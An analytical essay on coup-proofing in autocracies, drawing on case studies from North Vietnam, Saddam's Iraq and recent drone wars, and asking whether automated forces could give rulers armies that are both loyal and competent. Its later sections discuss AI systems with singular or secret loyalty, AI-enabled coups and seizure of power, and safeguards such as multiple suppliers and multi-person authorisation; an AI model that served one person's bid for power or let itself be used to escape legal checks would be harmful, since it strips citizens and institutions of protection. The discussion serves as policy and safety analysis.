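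Samuel Huntington argued in his influential *The Soldier and the State* (1957) that armies become professional when politicians stay out of military affairs. Talmadge finds it hard to name an autocracy that has tried this. In her account, the purpose of political interference matters more than the amount. North Vietnam's ruling party, for example, interfered in everything, but mostly to win the war.

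Dan Reiter argues more broadly in *Avoiding the Coup-Proofing Dilemma* (2020) that regimes can consolidate political control over an army without giving up military power. Nazi Germany is an extreme example. Hitler had every soldier swear an oath to him personally in 1934, removed the war minister and the army's commander in 1938, and secretly gave senior generals large sums of money and, in some cases, country estates. None of this stopped the army from promoting skilled officers, training hard or letting junior commanders use their judgement.

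German officers did try to kill Hitler and seize Berlin in July 1944, when the Allies were closing in from both sides. Under McMahon and Slantchev's model, officers facing such a threat should be loyal. But the plotters hoped that a new government could get better peace terms than Hitler could. Like the soldiers in Mali, they thought that replacing the ruler would change the course of the war.

Recruiting from a privileged group can also work if the group is large enough. McMahon and Slantchev describe how apartheid South Africa reserved military leadership and, for a time, all combat roles for whites. Whites made up roughly a sixth of the population, so the army could still select for ability among them. A ruler who trusts only his own tribe has far fewer people to choose from. White South Africans could also change the government through elections instead of a coup.

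Officers who share a ruler's privileges may still overthrow him. After the 1966 coup in Burundi, officers from the Tutsi minority dominated the ruling military council, where only three of the 17 members were Hutu. Tutsi officers then overthrew Tutsi presidents in 1976 and 1987. Shared privilege gives officers a reason to defend their group's position, but another member of the group can defend that position just as well as the current ruler.

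### Long wars

The threat of foreign conquest can give officers a common interest with a ruler they dislike. This may help explain why Talmadge and Piplani found that long wars between states reduce the risk of a coup. They used event history models, which estimate how the chance of an event changes over time and with circumstances, and found no evidence that war makes coups more likely.

They attribute the lower risk to the obstacles that a long war creates for plotters. McMahon and Slantchev would explain it differently. In a long war, the ruler and his generals can both see how dangerous the enemy is, so they have less to disagree about, and the generals do not want to inherit the fighting. On this view, coups should be most likely after a long peace, when every threat is hypothetical. Units stationed near the capital during the war could help distinguish the two explanations. They can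 still stage a coup, so if they also stay loyal, fear of inheriting the war is probably part of the reason.

Some of the effect may also come from which rulers fight long wars. A ruler who fears his army may avoid a war or end it early, so the rulers still fighting after several years may have been safer to begin with.

A long war is a bad way to improve an army. Iraq fought for almost six years before Saddam loosened his controls on the army, and he tightened them again afterwards. McMahon and Slantchev suggest that a sudden end to the threat could be especially dangerous for a ruler, because it leaves a strong army without an enemy. Some rulers might prefer to keep a conflict going.

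### Why personalist rulers struggle to copy this

The officers in these cases had reasons to stay loyal that did not depend on their being incompetent. North Vietnam's generals belonged to the party they would have had to overthrow. White South African officers wanted to defend a social order, and Hitler's generals wanted to keep their estates. In McMahon and Slantchev's terms, a ruler can keep a general loyal without making him less competent, by raising the value of the general's present position or the cost of a coup.

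Personalist rulers have trouble making such rewards believable. A party's promise of a career can hold even when the leader turns against an officer, because other powerful members want the same promise kept to them. A personalist ruler can take back an estate or a command whenever he likes, and his officers know it. He could limit his own power by creating a party or council strong enough to protect them, but it would also be strong enough to replace him. Talmadge describes personalist regimes as deliberately lacking institutions independent of the leader.

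Building an institution also takes time. North Vietnam's party and army had been developing since the 1930s and 1940s. Diem took over a war-damaged country with almost no working national institutions and faced plots from the start.

A personalist ruler also cannot count on a foreign threat to keep his officers loyal. His own controls on information may leave him knowing much less about the enemy than his generals do. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, that gap in knowledge is what makes coups possible.

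It is easier for a ruler to lift his controls on part of the army than on all of it. Thieu could tolerate a good division on the northern border because it was far from Saigon. Saddam could retrain the Republican Guard after 1986 partly because he had put a new guard between it and himself. Both rulers got some units that could fight and kept most of their old controls on the rest.

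## Did earlier military technology ease the trade-off?

A ruler who is afraid to loosen his controls on the army can try to compensate by buying better equipment. Saddam Hussein bought Soviet tanks and French radars, Saudi Arabia bought American fighters, and several African governments have recently bought Turkish drones. No fully automated army has fought a war, so these purchases are the closest evidence on whether machines can make up for a badly run army.

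Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, describes an army as combining labour and machinery to produce security. Tanks can replace some infantry, but each also makes the other more useful, so adding more tanks without infantry brings smaller and smaller gains. Armies have long wanted to replace soldiers, and Gartzke thinks the need for human judgement on the battlefield held them back. If he is right, a ruler who damages his officers' judgement also reduces the value of the equipment he buys for them.

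### Air defence in North Vietnam and Iraq

*Technology, Civil-Military Relations, and Warfare in the Developing World* (Biddle and Zirkle, 1996) compares how North Vietnam and Iraq used advanced air defences against the United States. Iraq had the more modern system but got much less out of it. Biddle and Zirkle attribute much of the difference to relations between rulers and their officers.

North Vietnam received its first Soviet anti-aircraft missiles in 1965. Soviet crews fired them at first while training Vietnamese crews to take over. Few of the missiles hit anything, but they forced American pilots to fly low, where ordinary guns could reach them. American aircraft carried missiles that homed in on radar signals, so the Vietnamese learned to switch on their radars only briefly. They also moved their batteries often and built dummy sites. By December 1972, they had worked out how to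 aim at B-52 bombers through heavy jamming, and they shot down 15 of them in 11 days. From Balloons to Drones' *Your grandfather was a spy!* puts American losses in the Vietnam air war at more than 3,300 fixed-wing aircraft. That total covers the whole war, so the North's air defences caused only some of those losses.

Iraq's air-defence network, called KARI, came from the French company Thomson-CSF. It connected Soviet and Western missiles and guns to more than 500 radars at about 100 sites, according to *Looking Back at Iraqi Air Defences during Operation DESERT STORM*, published by From Balloons to Drones. In the first hours of the 1991 war, American helicopters destroyed radar posts in the south-west, and waves of aircraft flew through the gap undetected. Within days, many Iraqi batteries were firing without radar guidance because their crews feared attracting a missile. The coalition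 lost only about 40 aircraft to enemy action in six weeks.

Poor relations between a ruler and his officers can waste good equipment in several ways. A missile battery's radar operator needs long practice to pick out real aircraft on a screen full of false echoes, and the ruler may have kept him from training abroad with the people who built the radar. The battery commander has to decide within seconds whether to switch on his radar, but he may have learned that acting without permission is dangerous. The air force may be unable to tell him where its own planes are because the ruler discourages contact between the services. If a missile misses, other batteries need to know why so they can change their methods, but an officer who expects punishment for failure will probably report a hit.

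Complicated equipment makes this problem worse because crews have to complete more steps correctly. In a hypothetical example, a simple weapon needs three steps and an advanced one needs eight, and every step must succeed. Good crews complete each step correctly 99 per cent of the time and bad crews 90 per cent. Good crews then succeed with the simple weapon 97 per cent of the time and bad crews 73 per cent. With the advanced weapon, good crews succeed 92 per cent of the time and bad crews 43 per cent. The gap doubles, even though the crews are the same. A ruler who buys advanced weapons for a badly trained army may therefore fall further behind a well-trained enemy who buys the same weapons.

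Designers can reduce the number of steps that people have to perform. Iraq's air-defence network, KARI, did some of this by collecting radar reports and passing targets to the batteries. But once American bombs had cut the links between command centres and batteries, each crew had to do this work itself. Unlike North Vietnam's crews, Iraq's had not spent years improvising. Automating a task can leave crews without the skill to do it themselves when the equipment fails.

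The two air defences also faced very different attacks. KARI's designers had Israel and Iran in mind, so coverage was best to the east and west, and the system could manage only 20 to 40 hostile aircraft at a time. Against 400 aircraft, even perfect crews would have left at least nine in ten unmanaged. Most Iraqi radars could not detect stealth aircraft. The American air force had also spent the 18 years since Vietnam working out how to defeat air defences like North Vietnam's. North Vietnam had years to learn, while Washington put many targets off limits and the Soviet Union kept sending missiles, whereas Iraq had only six weeks and was under an embargo.

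No Iraqi officer corps could have stopped that attack. Biddle and Zirkle's comparison is more convincing about why North Vietnam's defences kept improving under attack and Iraq's did not. Even there, the difference in available time is a serious rival explanation, because most of North Vietnam's improvements took months or years.

### Chemical weapons, nuclear weapons and allies

Some weapons reduce how much a ruler needs his army. Sudduth reviews research, covering 1970 to 2001, on what coup-proofed states use in place of a good army. It starts from the premise that each extra dollar spent on an army buys less protection if political controls keep the army from using new tanks well. A ruler who faces a foreign threat should then spend the dollar on something else, such as a chemical weapons programme, or look for an ally.

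The researchers measured coup-proofing with Pilster and Böhmelt's index of rival ground forces. After allowing for the rivals each country faced, they found that countries with higher scores were more likely to pursue chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and to have defence alliances, as predicted. The special units that look after such weapons do not explain the link with weapons, because the index counts only troops who fight on the ground.

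They also measured whether a government drew its leaders and officers from an ethnic minority, as apartheid South Africa's did. Their model put the chance of possessing nuclear weapons at 98 per cent for a country with such a regime and 43 per cent for an otherwise similar country without one. Only eight states had nuclear weapons in 2001, so both figures are far too high for an ordinary country. They are some evidence of the effect's direction but very little evidence of its size.

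Weapons programmes are also secret, which makes the data unreliable. The researchers asked several experts whether Peru had ever pursued chemical weapons, and none could say for certain. Alliances could be a cause of coup-proofing rather than a result of it. The political scientist Hillel Frisch has argued that a ruler with a powerful patron, especially the United States, can risk dividing his army because the patron will defend the country.

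Iraq is the clearest example of a ruler deliberately substituting technology for a larger army. Saddam feared that a larger conventional army would endanger him, and his government turned to poison gas against Iranian attacks. Gas suits such a ruler because a few trusted artillery and air force units can deliver it without large manoeuvres. But Iraq still lost the Faw peninsula in 1986, after about three years of using gas. In 1988, gas helped retrained troops break through Iranian lines, so it was more useful to a better army. Nuclear weapons might have deterred an invasion of Iraq, but like gas, they could not have recaptured Faw on their own.

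Alliances have a different drawback, which is that the other side has to agree. McWard and Yoon (2024), in *Preventing Coups and Seeking Allies*, find that coup-proofing makes an alliance less likely when the potential ally is itself under serious threat. The main reason is that a coup-proofed army would be little help in defending the ally. A ruler who has coup-proofed his army can therefore most easily find protection from a country that doesn't need his help. When coup-proofed regimes do get an alliance while facing a serious threat, they make more policy concessions in return.

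### Who buys armed drones?

A crew on the ground flies an armed drone such as the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, watches its camera feed and fires its missiles. Allen (2025), in *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa's Armed Conflicts*, describes a typical TB2 package as six aircraft with ground control stations, video terminals and support equipment. Crews need months of training.

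Drones could appeal to a ruler who distrusts his army because a few people can operate them from one place. In *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think*, Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016) point out that the regime's most loyal followers can supervise them there. They also say autocratic leaders are especially likely to seek armed drones, and quote an American official who expected such leaders to prefer full automation.

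Later research makes the link between autocracy and drones look weaker, or at least more recent. *Droning On* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2017) found that democracies and autocracies were both more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drones. *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) followed countries from 1994 to 2019 and found that regime type made no significant difference before 2011, but that non-democracies then became much more likely to pursue and acquire armed drones. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, by the same three researchers in Al Majalla, puts the difference for the years from 2011 to 2019 at more than eightfold: a country that was not a democracy had over eight times a democracy's chance of obtaining such drones.

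The researchers attribute the change to supply. The United States restricted its exports, and China entered the market with fewer restrictions. Nine of the eleven countries that bought Chinese armed drones were not democracies when they first acquired them. This could happen even if autocrats wanted drones no more than democrats did, since they may simply have found a seller. Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) reports that Turkey has since taken over much of China's market, so the pattern may also have changed after the study ended.

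Regime type is a poor indicator of how much a ruler fears his officers. North Vietnam and Saddam's Iraq were both dictatorships, but only Saddam had much reason to fear a coup. A better test would compare drone purchases by autocrats with and without a recent history of coups.

How governments use their drones is a little more informative. Drone Wars UK's *Proliferation of armed drones continues apace resulting in numerous civilian casualties* finds that more than forty states now operate large armed drones, and that more of them have carried out strikes inside their own borders than in other countries. Drones may be useful to a ruler who doubts that his soldiers will attack their fellow citizens, but also to any government with an insurgency at home.

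### Azerbaijan, Ethiopia, Sudan and the Sahel

In 2016, Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann expected current drones to matter little in wars between states, because they flew low and slowly and air defences could easily shoot them down. Four years later, drones helped Azerbaijan defeat Armenia. Each war below involved either a government with political reasons to distrust part of its armed forces or an army that had taken power itself. There is much less public evidence about who flew and serviced the drones than about who sold them.

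| | Main suppliers | Crews and support | Effect on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijan, 2020 | Turkey and Israel | Azerbaijani crews, by the government's account, with Turkish training; Armenia alleged direct Turkish help | Azerbaijan's troops retook large areas in 44 days |
| Ethiopia, 2021–22 | The UAE, Iran, Turkey and China | China trained some Ethiopian operators; the role of foreign crews is disputed | The government stopped an advance on the capital and then retook ground |
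| Sudan, since 2023 | Turkey and Iran for the army; the UAE, among others, for its rival | Largely undocumented | The army retook Khartoum but lost the main city in Darfur |
| Mali and Burkina Faso, since 2022 | Mostly Turkey | Largely undocumented; Russian fighters supported Mali's army on the ground | The governments held or retook some towns without defeating the insurgents |

The Aliyev family has ruled Azerbaijan since 1993, when a military rebellion drove out an elected president. Special police units attempted a coup in 1995. In 2020, Azerbaijan flew old, unpiloted biplanes over Armenian positions in Nagorno-Karabakh to draw fire from air defences and reveal their locations. Drones then destroyed many of those defences, and later tanks, guns and supply trucks. The University of Pennsylvania's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You* credits Turkish drones with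 helping Azerbaijan to win.

Azerbaijan still needed soldiers to take the ground. Its infantry reached the hilltop town of Shusha through forests and ravines and captured it in close fighting, which ended the war. About 2,900 Azerbaijani soldiers died in six weeks. Turkey had also been training the country's officers since the 1990s, so Azerbaijan's army may have been fairly good by then. The victory is therefore weak evidence that drones can make up for a bad army.

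**Ethiopia.** The Ethiopian army was in much worse condition. Tigrayans, from a region in the north, had held many of its senior posts, but a new prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, replaced many of them after 2018. When war with Tigray's leaders broke out in November 2020, some Tigrayan soldiers changed sides, and the government detained others. The army had lost many of its most experienced officers, and by November 2021 Tigrayan forces had come within 200 kilometres of the capital.

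According to Allen, cheap air power from drones helped the army turn the Tigrayans back. The Tigrayans had advanced a long way from home along a few roads, and they had neither drones nor substantial air defences. By 2022, government forces had surrounded Tigray's capital, and Tigrayan leaders agreed to a ceasefire and disarmament.

Ethiopia comes closest to showing that drones can rescue a politically damaged army, but the government also had other help. It called up large numbers of recruits, regional militias fought beside them, and Eritrea's army attacked Tigray from the north. Drones could stop a column on a road even if the Ethiopian officers nearby were incompetent. Surrounding a city took many soldiers, and the government managed it partly by sending more men than its opponents could.

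**Sudan.** Omar al-Bashir, who ruled for thirty years, built up the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) as a counterweight to his army. The two forces removed him together in 2019 and went to war with each other in April 2023. Allen attributes more than 90 per cent of the recorded drone strikes in that war to the army. The army's Turkish and Iranian drones were crucial to the offensives that pushed the RSF out of Khartoum in late 2024 and 2025.

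The army's advantage did not last. The RSF had no air force, but it obtained Chinese and Serbian drones, as well as small exploding ones. In July 2024, a drone struck a cadets' graduation ceremony and nearly killed the army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan. From September 2024, the RSF used swarms of drones to attack El Fasher, the last big city the army held in Darfur, and it captured the city in October 2025. Drones had given the army a cheap way to make up for weak infantry, but they later helped the RSF too, and they gave armed opponents a new way to attack a leader.

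The military governments of Mali and Burkina Faso, in the Sahel, came to power in coups between 2020 and 2022 and bought Turkish drones to fight jihadist insurgents. According to Allen, the drones have helped them hold or take back territory. Mali's army and its Russian allies retook the northern town of Kidal in November 2023. But by late 2025, jihadists were blocking fuel convoys on the roads to Mali's capital. They can do this without massing fighters in the open, so drones have few good targets. The jihadists have also begun to use small drones, including in an attack on Djibo in Burkina Faso in February 2025.

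Allen finds a similar pattern in Somalia, where American and Turkish drones have helped the government retake territory. The militants responded by spreading out and moving to places that are harder to surveil, and they attack where the government has too few soldiers to hold the territory it has retaken. Drones work best against forces in the open with long supply lines and little air defence, so enemies will try to avoid those conditions when they can.

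Enemies can also buy drones. Schwartz, Chin and Bartos argue that drones make conflicts longer, deadlier and more likely to draw in outsiders. The number of non-state groups launching drone attacks rose from six in 2018 to 91 in 2023. In Libya, Turkish drones, better air defences and jamming equipment helped the government in Tripoli defeat an offensive in 2020. The government was then too weak to retake the east, where its opponents had foreign backers and their own drones.

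None of these wars shows the effect of drones alone on a badly run army, because the governments that got drones often got advisers, money and allied soldiers at the same time, sometimes from the same country. Suppliers can also attach conditions to that help, which creates political as well as military danger.

### Air defence in the Gulf

The Gulf monarchies have spent heavily on American missile defences, which automate much of the interception. A computer tracks the incoming missile, calculates where to meet it and guides the interceptor. The crew still has to keep the system working, decide what to shoot at and avoid hitting friendly aircraft. A ruler can safely let the officers who run it become as skilled as they like, because a missile built to hit aircraft is little use for seizing a ministry in a coup.

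Air defence systems have a mixed record. On 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit the oil plants at Abqaiq and Khurais in Saudi Arabia and briefly cut the country's oil output by about half. Slow or inattentive crews could have caused the failure to stop them, but a simpler explanation is that the Saudis had arranged much of their equipment to meet ballistic missiles from Yemen, while these weapons flew low and came from the north. Iraq had a similar problem in 1991, when its radars faced the wrong way.

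The Emirates had more success in January 2022, when their crews used THAAD, an American system against ballistic missiles, to shoot down a missile that the Houthis had fired at Abu Dhabi. This was the system's first use in combat. It is only one result, from a small, well-paid force with years of American training, but it is evidence that a Gulf state can find and train people for a very demanding technical job without solving every problem in its army.

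Foreigners provided much of Qatar's missile defence. On 23 June 2025, Iran fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid, the American air base there, after giving notice of the attack. According to American officials, American and Qatari crews intercepted 13 of them with Patriot missiles. Americans also supplied much of the warning, because their satellites can detect a launch long before a radar in the Gulf can.

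Interception rates from Iran's missile and drone attacks on the Gulf states in 2026 need the same care. A rate for a whole country combines the work of local crews with that of American crews, ships, aircraft and satellites. To judge the local officers, one would have to compare batteries they ran alone with batteries Americans ran when both faced similar attacks. Even excellent results would only show performance at a task in which the enemy comes to the defender and a computer does most of the calculation.

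Cheap drones make that task harder by adding decisions. A commander who fires an expensive interceptor at every drone may have none left for the ballistic missile that follows. He has to decide which targets to leave to guns, jammers or fighters, and these weapons often belong to other units or services. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* also describes how better guidance and engines are making one-way attack drones more like short-range missiles. Air defence against mixed attacks therefore needs more of the cooperation between services that coup-proofing discourages.

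### What machines could do without good officers

Badly run armies have used machines most successfully to watch open ground, strike exposed targets from the air and intercept missiles aimed at a known place. A small crew can do each of these from a fixed base, with most of the skill built into the equipment, and a ruler can choose that crew carefully or hire foreigners. Drone video also lets commanders at headquarters see a strike themselves, so they rely less on reports from frightened officers. Carrying out a threat to use gas or nuclear weapons against an invader also takes very few people.

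Taking and holding ground still depended on soldiers and the officers who led them. Infantry had to capture Shusha, and Libya's government lacked the troops to follow up its success at Tripoli. In Somalia, an American drone killed the leader of the jihadist group al-Shabaab in 2014, but the government's overstretched troops have struggled to hold territory. Drones can serve as the aircraft in one of Talmadge's complex operations, but someone still has to direct the tanks, infantry and artillery.

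Technology has also done little to give these armies the ability to adapt, which was the great strength of North Vietnam's missile crews. A new weapon often works well until the enemy changes methods. The army using it then needs people who notice the change, admit that the weapon is failing and are allowed to try something else. The Sudanese army and the governments of the Sahel faced opponents who adapted within a year or two.

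The machines in all of these cases replaced human muscle, eyesight or calculation but left most of the judgement to people. Gartzke expects automation to reverse an older trend by making the biggest difference to ground forces, which earlier machines were least able to replace. Brigades of machines able to hold a town or change a plan would supply some of the judgement that coup-proofing destroys in officers. The failures at Faw and in the Sahel do not show whether such brigades would work, because only people could do that job in those wars.

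## How could automated forces remove the trade-off?

A ruler who fears a coup restricts his army because officers and soldiers can turn against him. If machines did the fighting and most of the tactical deciding, and always obeyed him, he would have much less reason for those restrictions. He could let his forces train hard, share information and act without waiting for the palace. Nobody has tested this idea, because no such army exists. It combines findings about human armies with predictions about machines, in four premises:

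1. A coup needs armed people who are willing to take part or at least stand aside.
2. Coup-proofing harms an army in battle through measures aimed at people, such as promoting cousins and banning large exercises.
3. Engineers can make machines obey a ruler without those measures.
4. Machines can supply the fighting skill that officers and soldiers supply now.

If all four hold, a ruler could have an army that is both loyal and competent.

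The premises about human armies have decent support. Successful coups have almost always needed soldiers. A few battalions have been enough when the plotters could keep other units from intervening, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson and co-authors on how small groups could use AI to seize power. Iraq's army fought better against Iran after Saddam Hussein loosened his restrictions on its officers, although Iran was also weaker by then.

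Armies also fight badly for reasons other than coup-proofing. If Kenneth Pollack is right that upbringing taught many Arab officers to wait for orders, a ruler who lifted every restriction would still have hesitant lieutenants. Machines might solve that problem too, because their designers would decide how they respond when a plan fails. Automation could therefore improve an army more than ending coup-proofing would, especially in a rich state with few skilled soldiers.

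The premises about obedience and skill are predictions, and one could be true without the other. The argument requires both, but engineers might build machines that obey perfectly and fight badly, or that fight well but sometimes ignore the ruler.

### Who has made the argument?

Most people who have made parts of this argument were worried about repression, or about American competition with Russia and China, and said little about coup-proofing itself.

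In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015), Work, then the second most senior civilian in the US Defense Department, said that authoritarian regimes see people as the weak link and will "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann quoted this prediction in their article on drones. Work's main evidence was the Soviet Union, which had planned a completely automated system for finding targets and striking them with precision weapons. He also quoted Russia's chief of general staff, who thought that a fully robotic unit able to conduct operations independently might soon exist.

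This is weak evidence about coups. A government can distrust its people because it expects mistakes or because it expects rebellion, and Work did not distinguish between the two. The late Soviet Union was an established single-party state that had fairly little to fear from its officers, so it may have wanted automation mainly for speed. Work came closer to the coup-proofing argument in comments that the Daily Herald reported. He said authoritarian regimes might prefer weapons that act independently because a few leaders could then keep the ability to take action to themselves.

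Work accepted that distrustful rulers would want automated forces, but he did not expect such forces to win, and he did not think machines could replace the skill of good soldiers. He bet on Americans who had grown up with technology and democracy and would use machines to fight better themselves. He also thought that authoritarian governments might respond by giving their own people more initiative, which would make their armed forces more meritocratic.

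In *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* (2016), Horowitz and colleagues argued more narrowly that drones help autocrats repress domestic opponents. Autocrats have often had trouble getting large numbers of troops to fire on their fellow citizens, and drones reduce the number who have to agree. The researchers expected states to go on using drones this way, though they doubted that drones would decide wars between states.

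Horowitz later extended the idea from remote-controlled aircraft to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he wrote that autocracies do not trust their people and so would find it attractive to let algorithms make some military decisions. He wrote that democracies also have reasons to use AI, since it could reduce the burden of war on the population and the risk to soldiers. An autocrat may buy automated weapons for the same reasons, so the purchase alone is poor evidence that he fears a coup.

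In *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression*, a 2016 post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, Heather Roff looked at what rulers have to pay for loyalty. Rulers usually stay in power by rewarding the supporters they need. Autonomous weapons don't have to be paid, so a ruler who used them for repression could spend less on his supporters, and might even frighten them into backing him. Roff considers the objection that a government still needs people to run its institutions, and that these people will want something in return. She answers that nobody has yet seen a system of oppression that did not rely on people. The lack of precedent is a good reason to be unsure what would happen, but it does not show that such a system would work.

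Forethought considers the most extreme case, in which AI systems surpass the best human experts and can control robots able to replace soldiers completely. A single person might then carry out a coup without any human support. Much of the report concerns elected leaders who use automated forces to escape legal limits on their power. *Automating the Kill Chain* quotes Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expressing a similar worry. A dictator has already escaped most legal limits, but the same forces could protect him from his officers.

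Even a dictator now relies on supporters who can abandon or overthrow him. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the effects of very rapid AI progress, argues that he could put down an uprising without them if his army and police force were made up of drones and robots designed for total loyalty. But the paper also warns that automated armies could make coups more likely, because insiders, manufacturers or foreign hackers might take control of them. The ruler would therefore benefit only if he could prevent anyone else from taking control of his forces.

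*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) is more concerned with citizens than with rulers. It describes two ways in which security forces restrain a government. The forces can overthrow it or let others do so, and individual soldiers and police officers can refuse particular orders. The paper argues that AI could weaken both restraints because AI systems, "if successfully controlled", do not build independent power bases or defy authority out of personal conviction, though almost all of the argument depends on that condition.

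### Singular loyalty

An AI system has singular loyalty if it is openly designed to obey one person or small group. The idea comes from Forethought, which distinguishes it from secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve someone other than the system's apparent master. For example, a ruler might order an army of robots and have the manufacturer train them to put his commands first.

A ruler has to keep giving human subordinates reasons to stay loyal. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a general stays loyal only while his position is valuable enough, or the losses from a coup great enough, that treason isn't worthwhile. A machine built to obey has no position to improve, so it would not need these incentives. In Egorov and Sonin's model, an able adviser is dangerous because he can recognise an enemy who is likely to win, and join him. Software might estimate the enemy's chances just as well,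 but it would gain nothing by switching sides, so the ruler would get a better estimate without that danger.

Singular loyalty would also keep an army from standing aside during an uprising. In the earlier invented example of Paine's model, a ruler facing a moderate opposition survived 34 per cent of the time with a competent army, which often stood aside, and 50 per cent with a personalist army, which was more reliable but less skilled. An automated force that fought as well as the competent army and never stood aside, a combination no human army in the model can offer, would give him an 80 per cent chance of survival.

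The ruler would also find loyal troops much more easily. Quinlivan calculates that raising a division of 10,000 men from one trusted community requires a community of about 72,000 people. An automated division needs no such community, so even a ruler from a tribe as small as Saddam's could have as many divisions as he could afford. Loyalty might also last longer. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a regime can't be sure that its human supporters will always stay loyal, but it could store an AI system's values and copy them unchanged.

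Forethought does not expect military AI to be singularly loyal by default, because many people would press for systems that follow the law. It gives several reasons why a leader might get his way:

- The head of state is often the formal head of the armed forces, so he has a respectable reason to demand obedience.
- Designers may find it hard to specify when a machine should refuse an order, and officers may not trust a machine to judge.
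- In a crisis, a government may deploy systems before anyone has settled these questions.

In one of its scenarios, officials facing a rival power buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody has made clear which takes priority, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders that could enable a coup.

A dictator would meet less resistance from courts and legislators, but he would still have to decide whom the machines obey. A few months after Hafez al-Assad fell ill in November 1983, one of his favoured units moved into Damascus under his brother Rifaat. If Assad had owned an automated force that took orders from him alone, it might have done nothing while he was too ill to give any. If it had also accepted orders from a deputy, Rifaat would have had a strong reason to become that deputy. A ruler can reduce this problem by leaving instructions in advance, but he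 can't foresee every illness, kidnapping or broken radio link.

### Which coup-proofing measures would become unnecessary?

If an automated force were loyal only to the ruler, the ruler could drop most of the coup-proofing measures that have weakened human armies. The gain would vary by measure, because each one prevents a different part of a conspiracy.

**Officer rotation** would be the easiest coup-proofing measure to drop, because machines do not develop personal loyalty to a commander. The software controlling a brigade could stay with it for years and build up knowledge of the ground and the enemy. Saddam gained a similar benefit when he stopped constantly rotating his commanders after 1986, but he then had to worry about generals who had become successful.

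**Loyalty promotion** would lose most of its purpose, because most of the posts that rulers now fill with relatives would disappear. The ruler could test several versions of the control software against each other in exercises and use the best one. He would have no reason to avoid the most capable version, because officers would not join a conspiracy out of respect for software. He would still need a few people to run the tests and report the results honestly.

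**Limits on training** would have no purpose if the machines moved against the capital only on the ruler's orders. Software can also practise in simulation, without moving real tanks, and engineers can copy what it learns to every brigade at once. By contrast, Iraq's Republican Guard needed more than a year of hard training before it retook Faw, and most of the regular army never got that training. The ruler would still want large exercises with real weapons, because simulation can't show everything that goes wrong in mud, smoke and jamming.

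**Limits on communication** between units may be the most valuable measure to remove. Machines have no grievances to share, so an automated brigade could receive everything its neighbours detect, and an air force drone could warn the army directly. Reports might also be more accurate, because a machine would not hide the loss of a position for fear of punishment. A frightened official could still alter a report before it reaches the ruler.

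**Centralised command** is harder to classify because rulers use it to control both what the army is for and its small tactical moves. In a human army, controlling small moves helps the ruler control the army's purpose, since a colonel who can move his brigade without permission could move it towards the palace. An automated force could separate the two kinds of control, because its software might allow any manoeuvre near the front but require the ruler's personal authorisation for a move towards the capital.

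Forethought considers a somewhat similar rule for the opposite purpose, protecting citizens from their leaders. The rule would ban fully autonomous weapons from firing on people inside their own country, except foreign invaders. A ruler would choose a different rule, but both rules depend on software that limits where and against whom a force may fight, while leaving it free to act quickly within those limits.

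In the imaginary counterattack, an armoured brigade had two hours to hit an enemy column. An automated brigade could learn of the breakthrough from its neighbours and start moving within minutes. The guns and aircraft could adjust as the column turned north, without waiting for new approvals. The brigade might still fight badly, however, and deciding quickly would not help if the decisions were bad.

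**Counterbalancing** would have no purpose if the ruler had nothing to fear from his main army. He could send the guard's best weapons to the front, keep a reserve he could commit to battle and stop paying for duplicate forces and equipment. The army and the guard would be one force, so their units would no longer have to work together for the first time in battle.

But a ruler who worried about the people who build or control the machines might divide his forces again. Forethought recommends that governments buy autonomous weapons from several providers, and that these providers use AI from several different developers, so that no single provider or developer could subvert enough weapons for a coup. This would counterbalance manufacturers against one another, but it might bring back some of the old loss of effectiveness, since weapons from competing suppliers have to exchange data and fight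 together. Forethought also recommends that large groups of autonomous weapons act only on orders that several people have approved, or that senior officers command them only through human subordinates. Either arrangement would make it harder for one person to misuse the force, but it would also reintroduce delays and give the ruler more people to fear.

### Remote control needs fewer trusted people

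A ruler with a remote-controlled force would still need some of these measures, because human operators direct the weapons and can refuse an order, go on strike or conspire with one another. Their judgement also matters in battle, so a ruler who promotes them for loyalty or punishes them for honest reports can still make them less effective.

Remote control helps mainly by reducing the number of people a ruler has to trust. If 1,000 operators and mechanics could replace a division of 10,000 men, then by Quinlivan's arithmetic the ruler would need a trusted community of about 7,200 people instead of 72,000. The ten-to-one ratio is hypothetical, and real drones can need large ground crews, but a ruler with a small base of support might value even a modest reduction.

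An unnamed commenter on the Duck of Minerva post says that if riot-control robots needed human supervision, the operators could work unarmed in a few central locations, guarded by a small number of armed loyalists. Digital records would show what each operator did. Because no police officer would be in danger, the robots could rely more on non-lethal force, which would leave fewer martyrs for protesters to rally around. The commenter thinks more general AI might eventually replace security forces altogether.

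Gathering the operators in one place also makes it easier for them to plan a coup, because they meet every day, while officers in scattered garrisons have trouble meeting. If all the operators stop work, the whole force stops. A ruler would therefore probably still monitor their conversations and choose many of them for loyalty. He might also rotate them, even though a crew that has worked together for years would usually be better at the job.

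Remote-controlled and automated forces can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Horowitz notes in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that a remote pilot flies the MQ-9 Reaper, an American armed drone, and decides when it fires. An autonomous version would look the same, because only the software would differ. A ruler might therefore start with remote-controlled drones and later replace their pilots with software, without buying new aircraft.

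In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz says that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons systems since the early 1980s. A gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles does not make an army an automated force, because people still decide where to put the gun, when to turn it on and what the rest of the army should do. To remove the need for coup-proofing, machines would have to take over the work of the officers who could lead a conspiracy as well as the work of gunners.

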